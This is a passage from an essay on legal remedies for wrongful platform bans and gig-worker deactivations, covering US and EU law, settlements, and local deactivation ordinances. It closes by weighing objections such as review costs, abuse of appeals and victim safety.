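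Section 230 doesn't always protect a company that breaks a specific promise, but companies write their terms to promise very little. Meta's terms, for example, limit its liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid it in the past year, whichever is greater. European courts are less willing to accept such contracts. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice found parts of Facebook's terms invalid because they didn't require the company to tell users about a removal, warn them before blocking an account and reconsider after hearing their side.

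The US Constitution also limits what states can require of platforms. A 2021 Texas law required the largest platforms to explain removals and decide appeals within 14 business days. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which posts to show in their feeds, and sent the case back to the lower courts. A duty to give reasons interferes less with those choices than a duty to carry a post, so courts may uphold some appeal rules.

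A platform with legal immunity may still pay a powerful user. In January 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 suspension, even though a federal judge had dismissed his similar case against Twitter. Ordinary users have also had some success. Engadget reported in 2024 on five people who had taken Meta to small claims court over lost accounts, three of whom recovered at least one account. Sending someone to a hearing costs Meta more than reviewing the account again, so Meta may review it even if the claim would fail in court.

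State attorneys general have had limited success with social media companies. In March 2024, 41 of them sent Meta a letter, which had no legal force, asking it to do more about hacked accounts. Complaints to the New York office alone had risen from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023, and the officials objected to doing the company's customer service. Attorneys general achieved more for Uber and Lyft drivers, because they could sue under wage and labour laws. Settlements with the two companies in New York in 2023 and Massachusetts in 2024 gave drivers a way to appeal deactivations.

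Some states and cities have passed their own deactivation laws. Washington State guarantees ride-hailing drivers an appeal and uses a small charge on each trip to fund a centre that helps them. Colorado and Minnesota also require ride-hailing companies to explain deactivations and hear challenges. Seattle's ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, covers many other kinds of app work. It generally requires 14 days' notice before a deactivation, access to the records behind it and a human review. Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance on free speech grounds, but a federal judge refused to block it.

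There is little evidence on how these laws affect accuracy, but the need for them is easier to show. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared (Simet and Bacciarelli). The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if the true share of deactivated workers who were cleared were half as large, about one in four would have lost income over an accusation that the company later dropped.

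### Objections to stronger duties

Platforms object first to the cost. If TikTok spent ten minutes on each of the 15.4 million complaints it received in the EU in half a year, it would need about 3,000 full-time reviewers, nearly as many moderators as it has for the whole EU. That would be a poor use of money for deleted comments, but it is more reasonable for decisions that take away someone's income or access to an account they have used for years, which are a small fraction of the total. For minor penalties, a platform can follow eBay, which grants the first appeal against an unpaid-item strike.

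People will also abuse any appeals system, and more will try if a successful appeal brings compensation. Asking for a little more information deters many weak appeals, as the Reddit experiment showed. Compensation is riskier, since a fraudster could provoke a ban and then claim invented losses. Tying payments to earnings in the platform's own records, such as a driver's average weekly income, would prevent much of this. But it would exclude people who lose income earned elsewhere, like the dress shop owner who found her customers through Instagram.

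The most serious objection to careful review is that it leaves victims exposed for longer. A passenger shouldn't have to share a car with a driver just accused of assault. A company can prevent this by suspending the driver at once, then paying him for the lost days if it clears him. Seattle's ordinance allows immediate deactivation for egregious misconduct. If a suspension lasts three days, a driver earns €100 a day and one accusation in ten proves false, compensation would cost an average of €30 per suspension. The Platform Work Directive makes immediate suspension harder because it requires a human to decide even on suspensions, so companies will need staff on call at night.

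Some measures can protect victims without causing more wrongful bans. The remedies the Commission proposes for Meta's scam advertisements include checking who is behind each one. Verified identities make it harder for scammers to return under new names, and give honest advertisers evidence to cite when the software makes a mistake. The burden falls on small advertisers who have trouble producing documents, and on Meta, which would have to check them.

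Companies also warn that explaining decisions teaches offenders how to avoid detection. A driver who fakes trips could indeed learn from a detailed explanation which location data gave him away. But an innocent driver can't answer an accusation of fraud without knowing which trips it concerns. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A platform could likewise tell a driver which trips and which rule are at issue, keep its detection thresholds private and let an outside reviewer see the rest.
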